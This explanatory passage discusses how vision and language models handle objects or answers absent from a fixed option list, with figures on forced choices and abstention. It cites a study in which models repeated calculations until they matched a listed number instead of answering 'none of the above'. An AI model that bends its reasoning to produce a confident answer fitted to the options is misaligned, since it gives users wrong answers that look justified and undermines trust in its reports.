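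But models can also use reasoning to make an option fit. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that repeated a calculation until it matched a listed number instead of choosing "none of the above". This kind of failure occurred in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

### Answers without a list

Removing the label list solves the problem for unlisted objects that the model knows. When asked what a picture shows, the model can write "a fox" even if nobody thought of foxes beforehand. GPT-5-mini had already written 1.58198 before it looked for the nearest option, and without options it would presumably have stopped there.

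Removing the options can also make a model more likely to abstain. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on pictures paired with unanswerable questions. In one category, GPT-4o abstained on 57.1% of questions with options and 89.2% without them. LLaVA went from answering every question to abstaining on every question. A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions, so LLaVA's result doesn't show that it recognised them as unanswerable.

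The opposing view is that open-ended answers don't solve the problem. A language model divides a total probability of one among all the texts it could write, including "I don't know", and how much that answer gets depends on training. The model has learned no name for the newly invented gadget, so it may write the name of the most similar thing it has learned to name, as a closed-set classifier would. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it can also write "some kind of kitchen tool" or describe the parts, and a vaguer answer is often correct. But nothing in the format makes it choose the vague answer over a confident wrong name.

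Many uses also need the final answer to come from a list. A hospital has to enter one of its diagnostic codes, and a plankton survey has to add the animal to some column. If a program converts "fox" to the nearest available category, the answer becomes "dog" again. The free-form answer still helps if the program compares it with the list and can report that nothing matches. This comparison is easier than the one CLIP has to make, because the unlisted object now has a name.
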